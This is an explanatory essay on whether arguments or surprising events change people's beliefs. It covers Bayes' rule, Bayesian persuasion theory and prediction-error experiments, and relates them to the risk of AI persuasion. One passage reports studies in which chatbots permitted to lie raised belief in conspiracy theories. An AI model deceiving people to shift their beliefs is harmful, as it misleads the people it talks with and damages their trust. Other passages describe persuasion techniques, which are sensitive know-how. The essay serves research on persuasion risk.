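# Do Arguments or Surprising Events Change Beliefs, and What Follows for AI Persuasion Risk

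## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Psychologists and political scientists have long disagreed about how much words can change a person's mind. Some think a good argument will persuade most people who listen to it. Others think arguments rarely matter, and that people change their minds after something happens to them or around them. The disagreement has practical consequences now that AI chatbots are good at persuading people, because anyone who doubts that words change minds will worry less about chatbots and more about other uses of AI.

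A person might change sides on a public question after typing back and forth with a chatbot for twenty minutes. Experimenters have seen individual changes that large. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site about a feature in the journal *Science*, mentions a woman whose score went from 0 to 84.7. In Finland, opinion on joining NATO, the Western military alliance, changed after an event instead. For decades most Finns did not want to join. Then in February 2022 Russia, which borders Finland, attacked another of its neighbours, Ukraine, and within weeks polls found a majority of Finns in favour of joining, although the arguments for and against were mostly old ones.

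People who find the Finnish case more typical sometimes reason from it to a view about AI, in four steps:

1. Large shifts of opinion need surprising, emotionally charged evidence.
2. Text cannot supply such evidence.
3. So AI that persuades by text has a ceiling, a limit on how far it can move people however skilled it becomes.
4. So the greater threat is AI that helps someone stage events, that is, secretly arrange real happenings so that observers draw a false conclusion.

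Each step can fail on its own. Step 1 fails if people often change their beliefs a lot through small, unremarkable stages, or if a calm argument sometimes produces a large change at once. Step 2 fails if text can carry surprise or emotion, as a letter from the hospital or a page of leaked documents can. Step 3 can fail even if the first two hold, because a chatbot that moves each person only slightly but talks with fifty million of them could swing an election. Step 3 could also be true for another reason, such as that hardly anyone wants to discuss politics with a chatbot. Step 4 needs a premise that the list leaves out, because a limit on how much text can persuade does not by itself make anything else more dangerous. The missing premise is that staged events move people roughly as real ones do and that the people behind them can keep the secret for long enough.

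### For and against argument

The political theorist Sarah Stein Lubrano writes in *Why Talking Never Changes Someone's Politics*, a summary of her 2025 book, that "all the best evidence shows arguments do not change minds". She reports that people who watch television debates vote no differently afterwards. In *Episode 158* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she limits the claim to political views, since people do take good advice about how to fix a roof. She says people resist giving up a political view because doing so threatens their sense of being competent and good, and often their friendships. She explains this resistance by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's beliefs and actions conflict, which people relieve by explaining away the unwelcome evidence.

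The television result is weaker support than it looks, because a debate presents two opposed cases to the same audience. If both debaters are competent, their effects should roughly cancel, so average opinion should change little whether or not arguments work.

Stein Lubrano thinks relationships and actions change beliefs where argument does not, a point she made again in The New Republic's *Transcript* (2026). Her model case is a food co-operative in which people from the same few streets order groceries together, start talking about prices and supermarket waste, and eventually show up to defend one another against eviction. This change is gradual and involves no surprising event. Protest marches, which are public and emotional, have had no discernible effect on opinion by her reading of the evidence. She therefore doubts that words change beliefs, as the four-step reasoning does, but disagrees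 with step 1 because the shifts she believes in need no shock.

Girish Gupta's talk to AI safety researchers, *Being right is not a strategy* (2026), comes closer to step 1. As a journalist, Gupta had tied a paramilitary massacre in Colombia to a multi-billion-dollar company and had obtained the Venezuelan government's own spreadsheet of election results, which did not match the announced ones. The stories ran on front pages, but Gupta says they changed nothing, and that the shifts that did happen in those countries came from political whims and military defeats. Gupta concludes that facts are not enough and that a speaker has to make people feel something.

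Yet the remedy still relies on words. Gupta tells the researchers to tell stories and admit that they are frightened, and anyone can do both in text. This is awkward for step 2, as is Gupta's remark that the people in the room "talked me into" caring about AI safety.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, takes the opposite view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he said that strong enough arguments can produce the most dramatic changes of mind. His evidence comes from trick questions. In one, lily pads double their area every day and cover a pond on day 48, and people are asked when the pads covered half of it. Many feel sure the answer is day 24. The correct answer is day 47, and one sentence is enough to explain why. A patch that doubles daily was half its present size the day before. According to Freethink's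 *Why changing your mind is a feature of evolution, not a bug*, 83% of people who work through a set of such questions alone get at least one wrong, while groups of three or more get none wrong, because somebody sees the answer and persuades the others.

The lily pad problem is a roof in Stein Lubrano's sense, because its answer can be proved and nobody's friendships depend on it. Mercier thinks mass persuasion is very hard and almost never produces big changes in public opinion, since people who are bombarded with strangers' claims and cannot argue back do well to ignore most of them. He expects people to reason better among friends and colleagues. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2023) similarly argues that arguments can change minds, but only in favourable social conditions, and that the source may matter more than the quality of the argument. A chatbot fits neither of Mercier's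 settings very well, because it is a stranger that people can argue with.

*Trying to convince people you're right is underrated*, by the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026), makes the political case for argument and complains that many American progressives have lost the idea of persuading people that they are correct. A year earlier, in *The case against debate*, Yglesias (2025) had distinguished skill at debating from skill at persuading. Given that distinction, Stein Lubrano's evidence about televised debates has little bearing on persuasion. Both Yglesias's 2026 column and *Why Bother with Political Arguments?*, by the philosophers Kumar and May (2023), cite the example of same-sex marriage. Kumar and May note that the US Congress passed a bill protecting it with the votes of many Republicans, which would have been impossible ten years before, and they credit moral reasoning between people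 who trust each other. Stein Lubrano could credit the relationships instead, and we can't tell from this example which explanation is right, because the reasoning and the trust occurred together.

In *important findings about the persuasive power of facts*, Levine argues that the method of some research is biased against finding reasoning at all, because researchers ask random strangers disconnected questions that interest the researchers, then find that the answers aren't coherent. A person's reasons may be particular to that person. Levine's best evidence is a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot responded to each conspiracy believer's own stated reasons and weakened the belief, an effect that lasted at least two months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that chatbots are more persuasive in conversation than world-championship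 debaters.

### Belief, attitude, argument, event, surprise

A belief is something a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence, such as that Russia might one day attack Finland. An attitude is how far a person is for or against something, such as joining NATO. Evidence bears directly on beliefs and affects attitudes through them, but loyalty can stop a new belief from changing an attitude. Stein Lubrano gives the example of Donald Trump's voters. Before a jury convicted Trump, most of them thought that a felon should not be president. Afterward, a great many decided that it was fine. They believed that he had been convicted, but their attitude to him stayed the same, and they gave up their principle about felons.

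An argument is a set of reasons or reported facts offered in words to support a conclusion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction is morally sound, but it doesn't show how well a message works. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots with permission to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. The term "argument" here therefore includes dishonest arguments built on invented facts.

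An event is something that happens in the world and that people witness or learn of from the news. The line between events and arguments is blurry. Nearly every Finn learned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine through words and pictures, and a chatbot that mentions the invasion while making the case for NATO is offering an argument about an event. The invasion is an event because something new happened, however people learned of it.

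"Surprise" has two senses, and step 1 uses the word in both. Statistical surprise is how improbable a piece of evidence was, by a person's own expectations, before it arrived. Felt surprise is the emotion that accompanies a failed expectation. Any particular hand of thirteen cards from a shuffled pack has a chance of about 1 in 635 billion, but people don't usually feel surprised by the hand they are dealt. A football fan who gave her team a 60% chance may be shocked by a defeat she thought 40% likely. Emotional charge is different from both kinds of surprise. A family grieves a death they have expected for months, though it is hardly a surprise in either sense. An argument might be very surprising statistically without causing any emotion. For example, someone certain that the answer to a problem is 24 should find a proof that it is 47 very improbable.

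### What counts as a large shift

Researchers measure the size of a shift in at least four ways. Average movement is the mean change among the people studied, usually in percentage points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. The share who cross the midpoint is the proportion who move from one side of 50 to the other, which is closer to what people usually mean by "changing your mind." Persistence is the fraction of the immediate shift that remains when researchers ask again later. The fourth measure is the number of people reached, which depends on exposure, meaning whether the intended audience encounters the message.

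An invented example shows how much these can differ. A town of 10,000 adults is arguing over whether to replace its ferry with a bridge. Ten opponents of the bridge agree to talk with a chatbot that favours it. Eight of them move from 20 to 35 on the scale, one moves from 45 to 65, and one moves from 0 to 80. The average change is 22 points, and two of the ten have changed sides. A month later, they are on average 11 points above where they started.

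Now suppose instead that no one talks to a chatbot and the ferry runs aground. Everyone in town hears of it and moves 3 points towards supporting the bridge, though half of that shift wears off within a month. Before the accident, 4,600 people were above 50, another 4,600 were at 45 or lower, and 800 were at 49. The accident initially moves those 800 to 52.

| Measure | Ten chatbot conversations | Ferry accident |
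|---|---|---|
| Average movement among people reached | 22 points | 3 points |
| Share of people reached who cross the midpoint | 20% | 8% |
| Persistence after a month | 50% | 50% |
| People reached | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average movement across the whole town | 0.022 points | 3 points |

The chatbot does far better than the accident on the first two rows, but no opinion poll would detect its effect. The accident barely changed anyone's view, yet a poll that asked only "for or against?" would show support rising from 46% to 54%, and the local paper would report that the town had changed its mind. Comparing one person's dramatic conversion with a striking shift in a national poll therefore means comparing different rows of the table.

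The same distinctions appear in real results. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots shifted average belief substantially in both directions, but those arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more of the large individual changes. The 84.7 that 虎嗅网 mentions is a rating the woman gave on the spot, as the essay points out, so it is not evidence of persistence. The essay also reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, under 1%, were willing to chat with an AI about politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that chatbots moved people about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies.

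In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets a message, so that those who get it and those who don't differ, on average, in nothing else. The people who get no message, or an irrelevant one, are the control group, and any change in their beliefs shows how much would have changed anyway. In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control divide people into groups in a way that is close to chance. For example, if a bomb goes off halfway through a week of survey interviews, the people interviewed before it differ from those interviewed afterwards mainly in not having heard about it.

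Researchers cannot randomly assign events such as invasions, so evidence about events comes mostly from natural experiments and polls. The best evidence about arguments comes from randomised experiments on people who agreed to take part. These methods bias the comparison in different directions. Experiments on arguments guarantee exposure, which real campaigns have to compete for, so they can overstate the effect of arguments outside the experiment. Studies of events also capture the effects of the speeches, headlines and family quarrels that follow, so some of the measured effect of an event is due to arguments.

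## What probability theory says about arguments and surprising evidence

Step 1 of the four-step reasoning is, in one precise sense, a theorem. Probability theory's rule for how far evidence should move a person implies that a large change of belief requires evidence the person thought unlikely to turn up. But the theorem concerns only statistical surprise, not emotion, and it applies to arguments as much as to events.

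### Bayes' rule

The rule carries the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. It treats a belief as a probability, and it is easiest to apply to odds. A 10% belief is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To take account of a new piece of evidence, multiply the odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × Bayes factor

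Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her town's ferry is unsafe, and then reads a polished article arguing that it is. She thinks such an article would appear with probability 0.9 if the ferry were unsafe. But some people oppose the ferry, and she thinks one of them would have written the article with probability 0.6 even if the ferry were safe. The Bayes factor is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Her odds that the ferry is unsafe rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14%.

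Suppose instead that the ferry's engine fails mid-crossing, and she thinks this is ten times as likely on an unsafe ferry as on a safe one. Her odds that the ferry is unsafe become 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53%.

The breakdown changes her belief much more than the article does, but only because of the numbers in the example. An article that printed a leaked inspection report might also have a Bayes factor of 10, and a breakdown on a line where engines fail every month might have one close to 1. Psychologists have measured how people depart from Bayes' rule, so the rule is a standard to compare them with, not a description of how they think.

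### Why a large shift needs unlikely evidence

Call the woman's belief before the evidence p and her belief afterwards q. Another way to write Bayes' rule is

q = p × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence overall)

The probability in the first bracket can't be more than 1, so the overall probability of the evidence can't be more than p/q. Evidence can move a person from 10% to 90% only if she gave it a probability of at most 10/90, or about 11%, beforehand. Evidence she was 70% sure of seeing can move her from 10% to 14%.

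Nobody can consistently be 10% sure of something and also expect to be convinced of it soon. Someone who expected that should already be more than 10% sure. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, offers the rule of thumb that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your confidence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Economists have an equivalent result about persuaders. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, point out that nobody could use one successful free throw to convince you that a player is the next LeBron James, because free throws go in all the time and such a common event can't be strong evidence for something very rare.

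The bound doesn't work in reverse, since improbable evidence can leave beliefs unchanged. Any particular hand of thirteen cards is improbable, but it is usually no evidence of whether the dealer cheats, because it is equally improbable if the dealer is honest.

The improbable evidence can also arrive gradually. Suppose the woman reads eleven articles about the ferry, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5 and each giving reasons independent of the others. Together they have a Bayes factor of about 86, which takes her from 10% to just over 90%. She gave the first article a 63% chance of appearing and, after reading the first ten, gave the last an 86% chance, so she never had reason to feel surprised. Yet by her original beliefs, the chance that all eleven would appear was only about 3.5%, well below the limit of 11%. If the articles had all been copied from one press release, they would count as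 roughly one. Step 1 can therefore be true of statistical surprise and false of shocks, because a person can meet the requirement over several months of ordinary reading.

The evidence can also be text. If a stranger texts you claiming to have your bank card's PIN, you might think there is one chance in a thousand that this is true. The message then gives the four correct digits, which a guesser would manage one time in ten thousand. The Bayes factor is 10,000, so those four characters should raise your belief to about 91%. Probability theory gives no support to step 2, the claim that text cannot supply sufficiently surprising evidence.

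### Learning that something follows

So far the evidence has been something the person didn't know before, but many good arguments contain no new facts. A man in the ferry town may know that the ferry stops in high winds, that ambulances cross on it and that the only hospital is on the far side, without ever having put these facts together. An argument that connects these facts for him may well change his mind about building a bridge.

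Standard Bayesian theory has trouble explaining how an argument from known evidence can change beliefs. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained a shift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour observed that by Bayes' rule this argument should have had no force. Scientists were already certain of Mercury's motion, so its probability was 1 whether or not Einstein's theory was true, which made the Bayes factor 1 as well. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

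Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, replies that Einstein did learn a logical and mathematical fact, that his theory implied Mercury's motion. The standard theory cannot account for such discoveries, because it requires a rational person to be certain of every logical truth from the start. Garber thinks this absurd, since not knowing the first prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He would let people be unsure whether one thing follows from another and update when they find out. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that remedies of this sort fail and that the standard theory can deal with the Mercury case without them. Garber and Howson disagree about the mathematics, but both want the theory to let old evidence support a new hypothesis.

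If people can update on logical discoveries as Garber proposes, the p/q bound also applies to arguments. If the lily pad proof raises someone's confidence in the right answer from 10% to 90%, she must have thought beforehand that there was at most an 11% chance that a proof that would convince her existed.

Garber also describes a case where a theory's fit with known facts should not raise confidence in it. If the inventor built the theory to fit those facts, and knew from the start that it would, the inventor learns nothing from the fit. Conspiracy theories often fit the facts because they were built to, but the fit can still impress a newcomer who doesn't know how the theory came about.

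### Arguments from interested parties

The woman who read about the ferry allowed for the chance that someone would have written the article anyway. She should allow for a larger chance if the writer makes money from selling bridges. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a "clever arguer" who says only true things but chooses which ones to say. If each statement is some evidence for the arguer's side, it can seem that the listener has to accept whatever conclusion the arguer chooses.

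Yudkowsky's essay shows why not with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both kinds equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How confident you should be that the coin favours heads depends on why the speaker mentioned those flips.

| How the speaker chose what to report | Bayes factor | Belief that the coin favours heads |
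|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and reported how they landed | 8 | 89% |
| Wanted you to believe in heads, and picked any three heads | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head there was | 1/16 | 6% |

The same true sentence appears in every row, but the listener has to update on the fact that this speaker, with these motives, chose to say it. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that belief should rise as long as the clever arguer keeps producing points, then fall sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more. So a thin case from an able and motivated arguer can count against the claim.

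Scott Alexander goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around colliding planets, and found the book obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander began to doubt such arguments after reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. If a false claim would get just as convincing a defence as a true one, the Bayes factor of a convincing defence is 1, and hearing one should not change what you believe. Alexander thinks the habit of not being swayed by convincing arguments protects most people most of the time, but admits that people who have it will never find out that something basic they believe is wrong.

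This is a better argument for a ceiling on persuasion by chatbots than anything about shock or emotion. If a machine can write a polished case for any conclusion, the polish is not evidence that the conclusion is true. In the ferry example, the 0.6 rises to 0.9, so the woman should stay at 10%. This requires her to know that the machine would have argued for either side. The discount applies only to polish, so she should still give weight to a fact she can check or a proof she can follow. Yudkowsky also warns against stretching the discount too far. People who care about a question usually know their own side's best arguments already, and have no grounds for imagining that there are better ones they haven't heard. An awkward new fact should therefore still count against their view, even when an opponent has picked it out.

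### The most a persuader can get from an alert audience

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much an interested party can gain when the audience correctly allows for that party's interest. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that thirty of every hundred defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and must report the results honestly.

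With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, because each is 30% likely to be guilty and she convicts only at 50% or more. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

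The prosecutor can't get more than sixty convictions. The judge's beliefs, averaged over all hundred cases, must equal the 30% she started with. If she ends up at 50% or higher in some share of the cases, that share times 50% can't exceed 30%, so the share is at most 60%. In general, for a starting belief p and a threshold for action t, the persuader can succeed in at most p/t of cases. A judge who insisted on 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. This is the p/q bound again, stated as a success rate. It implies that people are easy to persuade when they are nearly persuaded already. Someone who switches sides at 50% could be won over at most nine times in ten if they start at 45%, and at most one time in ten if they start at 5%.

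Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor's gain is an upper bound for other forms of communication too, including those in which the speaker can't commit to honesty. But they assume throughout that the audience understands the process that produced the message, as the judge understands the investigation. If she believed the investigation was perfect when it actually incriminated everybody, she would convict all hundred defendants. Her belief in their guilt would average 100% instead of 30%, which couldn't happen if she knew how the investigation worked. After enough convictions she might become suspicious, so a deceiver does best to use this trick sparingly.

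The p/t limit therefore holds only if the audience knows that it might be facing a deceiver, and this is true of forged documents and staged incidents alike. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies an official report that a political leader may have doctored. A firm reads the report and has to decide how much to invest without knowing whether the leader doctored it. The firm can allow for the risk of doctoring if it knows how large the risk is, just as a person who suspects that someone staged an incident should treat it as weaker evidence.

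A persuader can also get past the limit without using false facts. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, the persuader offers a new interpretation of facts the audience already has. Suppose an entrepreneur has started five companies, of which the first two failed and the last three succeeded. An investor who assumes that her chance of success has stayed the same should give her next company a 57% chance. Then somebody tells the investor that the entrepreneur learned from the failures, so only the last three companies count. Under that interpretation, her chance is 80%. It also fits the record better, since it gives the actual sequence of failures and successes a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% if nothing had changed. The investor adopts it, even if in truth nothing had changed. The investor's mistake is to ignore that the persuader saw the record first and then looked for a flattering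 interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam think people are bad at allowing for the way persuaders select interpretations, since even social scientists struggle to.

In their model, a new story has to explain the facts at least as well as the audience's existing one, which limits how far it can change anyone's beliefs. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain fund is good, and had thought last year's high returns 35% likely. The most persuasive story a broker could tell about those returns would raise the 20% to 57%, which is 20 divided by 35. If the investor had thought the returns only 7% likely, the broker could convince him that the fund was certainly good. People are most open to a new story just after something has happened that their old one can't explain. So a surprising event may matter mainly because it makes arguments more persuasive, and an experiment that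 tested only events or only arguments would miss this.

By contrast, when several persuaders compete to explain the same facts, the winning stories tend to be ones that make the facts unsurprising, and these leave beliefs close to where they began. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why people seem so stubborn in general yet change their beliefs a good deal when they hear from a single persuader.

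### When the same evidence pushes people apart

Two people can both follow Bayes' rule, see the same evidence and move in opposite directions. Suppose Anna and Ben each think a ferry is 50% likely to be safe, and then the ferry company announces that it is safe. Anna is 90% sure that the company tells the truth, while Ben is 90% sure that it says the opposite of the truth whenever it talks about safety. After the announcement, Anna should be 90% confident that the ferry is safe and Ben 10%. Hearing the announcement again would not bring them closer together.

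Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, build an account of persuasion on results of this kind, which they credit to Jern and colleagues and to earlier work by Freeborn. Their example is the Senate hearing of September 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh both testified. Beforehand, 42% of Americans were unsure which of them to believe. Days later only 22% were, and 73% of Democrats believed Ford while 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The hearing was about as public and as emotional as an event can be, and it left the country more divided. (Undecided people taking sides would be enough to produce these totals, so they don't show that anyone went from one side to the other.)

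Freeborn and colleagues analyse a simple chain in which evidence bears on a background belief, such as whether a source is reliable, and the background belief bears on the disputed claim. The gap between two people on the claim then equals their gap on the background belief, multiplied by how much the claim depends on it. If one person moves towards the other on the background belief, their disagreement about the claim shrinks too. This chain is too simple to produce a case like Anna and Ben's, because both people in it read the evidence the same way and so move in the same direction. It does support their practical advice to agree on the background before bringing the evidence.

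They test this on 3,051 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their view award a "delta" to the reply that changed it. The researchers used a language model to classify replies by rhetorical strategy, then checked which strategies were associated with deltas. Conceding a point had the strongest positive association (a coefficient of +0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Changing the subject (−0.48) and challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) had negative associations. Logic and evidence had a small negative association (−0.16), and emotional appeals had no detectable one.

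One poster preferred a well-paid dull job to an enjoyable one that paid less. One reply began by saying what was wrong with this reasoning, and it failed. Another reply, in a thread that earned a delta, first agreed that going from $25,000 to $70,000 would be worth some boredom, then said that extra money matters less past a comfortable income.

The analysis doesn't show that concession causes people to change their minds. Polite people may both concede more and argue better, and some topics may make both concession and persuasion easier. The categories are also rough. The one for emotional appeals includes personal attacks, and the one for logic and evidence may count any mention of evidence, however badly used. *Change My View?*, a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that the language model's forecasts of who would award a delta were slightly worse than the reference forecast.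 Even if concession does work, it may work for a different reason. Someone who volunteers a point for the other side is plainly not reporting only the evidence that favours their own, and so deserves less of a discount as an interested party.

The existence of the data matters more than the coefficients to the dispute over whether words change minds, because these posters awarded deltas to strangers for typed replies, with no event involved. But they had asked for an argument, which most people never do, and a delta can mark a small qualification as well as a reversal.

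### Attention and trust

In *Can arguments change minds?*, Dutilh Novaes divides the exchange of arguments into three stages. First, the source has to get the person's attention. Then the person has to choose this source over the others competing for her time, which depends on whether she thinks it is competent and well disposed towards her. Finally, she weighs the argument itself. Failure at any stage means she doesn't change her mind, and even if she reaches the third stage and follows a good argument, she may still reject its conclusion.

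Bayes' rule shows why trust can matter more than content. The article about the ferry raised the woman's belief that it was unsound from 10% to only 14% because she thought it 60% likely that someone would write the article even about a sound ferry. Suppose she instead hears the same case from a friend who she thinks would be 90% likely to make it if the ferry were unsound and 10% likely if it were sound. The Bayes factor is then 9, and the same words raise her belief from 10% to 50%.

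One of the two real cases Dutilh Novaes gives is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation known for picketing the funerals of gay men and soldiers. She met other views at ordinary state schools, but they did not change her beliefs. In 2009 she joined Twitter to spread the church's message and got into long, fierce but friendly arguments with people who knew the Bible well, including a web designer in Jerusalem. They pointed out inconsistencies in the church's teaching, and by then she cared what they thought. She left the church in November 2012.

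Derek Black, whose father founded the white supremacist website Stormfront, went to college in Florida at 21 and began going to Friday dinners with a group of Jewish students. Black would cite a dozen studies on race and IQ. The others would reply with 150 newer and better ones and explain the statistics, and Black would drop that claim but keep the rest. This went on for a year or two, "one thing after another", until Black had no claims left. Black publicly renounced white supremacy in 2013.

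Both accounts are self-reports, and people are poor judges of why they changed their minds. Phelps-Roper and Black each ended up in a lasting relationship with someone from the other side of the argument, and Dutilh Novaes grants that the wish to belong may have contributed. Still, Black's description closely resembles the eleven articles about the ferry, with many small steps and no single shock among the reasons. An earlier shock came when a fellow student found out who Black was and told the college, and nearly everyone but the dinner group stopped speaking to Black. This affected whose arguments Black listened to for the next two years, though it provided no new evidence about race.

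## Laboratory studies of surprise and emotion

Bayes' rule is a standard for how far evidence should change people's beliefs. To measure how far it actually changes them, psychologists often use a simpler rule, in which people learn from the gap between what they expected and what happened.

### Learning from prediction error

The rule is

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

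The part in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate is usually between 0, for someone who ignores the outcome, and 1, for someone whose new expectation equals the outcome.

Suppose a commuter in the ferry town has timed nine crossings, which took 20 minutes on average, and the tenth takes 40. Her prediction error is 20 minutes. If she averages all ten crossings, she will now expect 22 minutes, so her learning rate is 0.1. But if she finds out that the company has switched to a slower boat, her nine old timings no longer apply and she should expect 40 minutes, a learning rate of 1. If she learns instead that the captain stopped to rescue a swimmer, she should still expect 20 minutes, a learning rate of 0. The delay is equally surprising in each case, but how much she should learn from it depends on its cause.

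Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, designed a video game to study this difference. A cannon in the middle of a circle fired balls at the edge, and the player placed a shield there to block the next one. The 39 players, whose average age was 20, could see the cannon while they practised. Then the researchers hid it, so the players had to work out its aim from where earlier balls had landed.

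Each player faced 240 shots in each of two kinds of block. In "changepoint" blocks, the cannon kept the same aim, with some scatter in where the balls landed, but switched to a new random aim before about 14% of shots. In "oddball" blocks, the aim drifted only slightly from shot to shot, but about 14% of the balls landed anywhere on the circle, regardless of the aim. A ball that lands far from the shield is therefore a sign of lasting change in a changepoint block, like the slower boat, but of a one-off event in an oddball block, like the swimmer.

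Overall, players moved the shield a little over half of the way towards the last ball. A surprising ball raised this fraction, the learning rate, in changepoint blocks and lowered it in oddball blocks, and the difference was large (coefficient 0.71, standard error 0.07). Surprise therefore had no consistent effect across the whole game (coefficient 0.03, indistinguishable from zero).

Nassar and colleagues also recorded the players' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Surprising balls produced a larger electrical response in both kinds of block, starting about a third of a second after the ball appeared. A larger response predicted more learning in changepoint blocks and less in oddball blocks. They found no brain signal that reliably predicted more learning in both kinds of block.

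Surprise therefore speeds up learning only when people interpret it as a sign of lasting change. The players knew how to interpret it because the researchers had explained each kind of block and let them watch the cannon at work. Citizens get no such guidance about political events. A Finn who watched Russia invade Ukraine had to judge whether Russia had become permanently more dangerous, and a voter whose favourite politician is caught lying can treat the lie as a lapse. An argument can influence such judgements either way, which is another reason to think that events and arguments work together.

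Very large surprises might protect an old belief. According to latent cause theory, which Boeltzig, Siestrup and colleagues (2026) describe, people revise an existing memory after a moderate prediction error, but after a large one they infer a different cause and store the event as a separate memory. The theory is about memories of particular episodes, and political beliefs may work differently.

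Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon*, adapted the prediction task to compare sudden and gradual change. They asked 109 students to predict a series of numbers between 0 and 50. In one block the average of the series jumped straight from 25 to 35, and in another it stayed at 30 for ten turns on the way. Students had a much higher learning rate after the jump. They also reacted more slowly on a second task, which the researchers take as a sign of surprise. The researchers think this explains why investors respond less to a slow change in share prices than to a sudden one.

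This doesn't establish step 1 of the four-step reasoning, the claim that large shifts need surprising evidence. People with a low learning rate still get close to the truth before long if the evidence keeps coming. Someone with a learning rate of 0.3 closes 30% of the remaining gap after each outcome, which adds up to 97% of the original gap after ten. Gradual evidence can move people just as far as surprising evidence, as happened with the eleven articles about the ferry.

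### Surprising facts about the real world

Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman (2021), in *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum*, tested beliefs people already held, which can carry stronger feelings than guesses about where a cannonball will land. They ran the study first with 704 people and then with another 1,073 who matched the US census demographically. Dolan (2021) describes the procedure in *Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction errors helps to change false beliefs*. Participants rated how far they believed 36 statements, some neutral (about shark attacks, for example) and some political. They were then randomly assigned either to guess a relevant statistic before seeing it or just to see it, and everyone rated the statements again.

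One statement was that the US justice system is fair to racial minorities. The matching question was how many times more likely African Americans are than White Americans to go to prison for a similar crime, and the researchers gave the answer as five. People changed their beliefs more when their guesses were further off, and those who guessed badly changed their beliefs more than those who hadn't guessed. Both results held for Democrats and Republicans, and for statements that suited either party.

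The researchers didn't assign people their errors, so the results don't establish that surprise caused the belief change. Someone who guessed "twice as likely" probably already had more faith in the justice system than someone who guessed "four times", and so had further to move. Belief change also rose linearly with the size of the error, as it would if everyone had the same learning rate and surprise had no special effect.

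The evidence that making a guess first helps is better. Munnich, Ranney and Song (2007), in *Surprise, Surprise*, cite an experiment in which people who estimated a disease's death rate before learning it gave the true figure more weight when recommending how much research funding the disease should get. A likely reason is that people who have just written down a wrong number can't easily feel that they knew the answer all along, a tendency called hindsight bias. A chatbot can easily ask for a guess too.

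Munnich and colleagues studied whether people remember surprising figures. They had 95 eighth-graders, aged about 13, guess eight quantities each, read the true figures and rate their surprise from 1 to 5. The pupils tried to recall four of the figures eight days later and the other four after twelve weeks. In the table, "improvement" is the error in the first guess divided by the error at recall, so a number below 1 means that the pupils' recall was less accurate than their first guess.

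| Quantity | True figure | Recall after | Average surprise | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal immigrants per 1,000 US residents | 3 | 8 days | 3.5 | 18.8 |
| Prisoners per 1,000 US residents | 7 | 12 weeks | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Average salary of a male athlete | $2.5 million | 12 weeks | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Calories in a non-diet soda | 150 | 12 weeks | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Households with a television, per 1,000 | 980 | 8 days | 2.0 | 0.6 |

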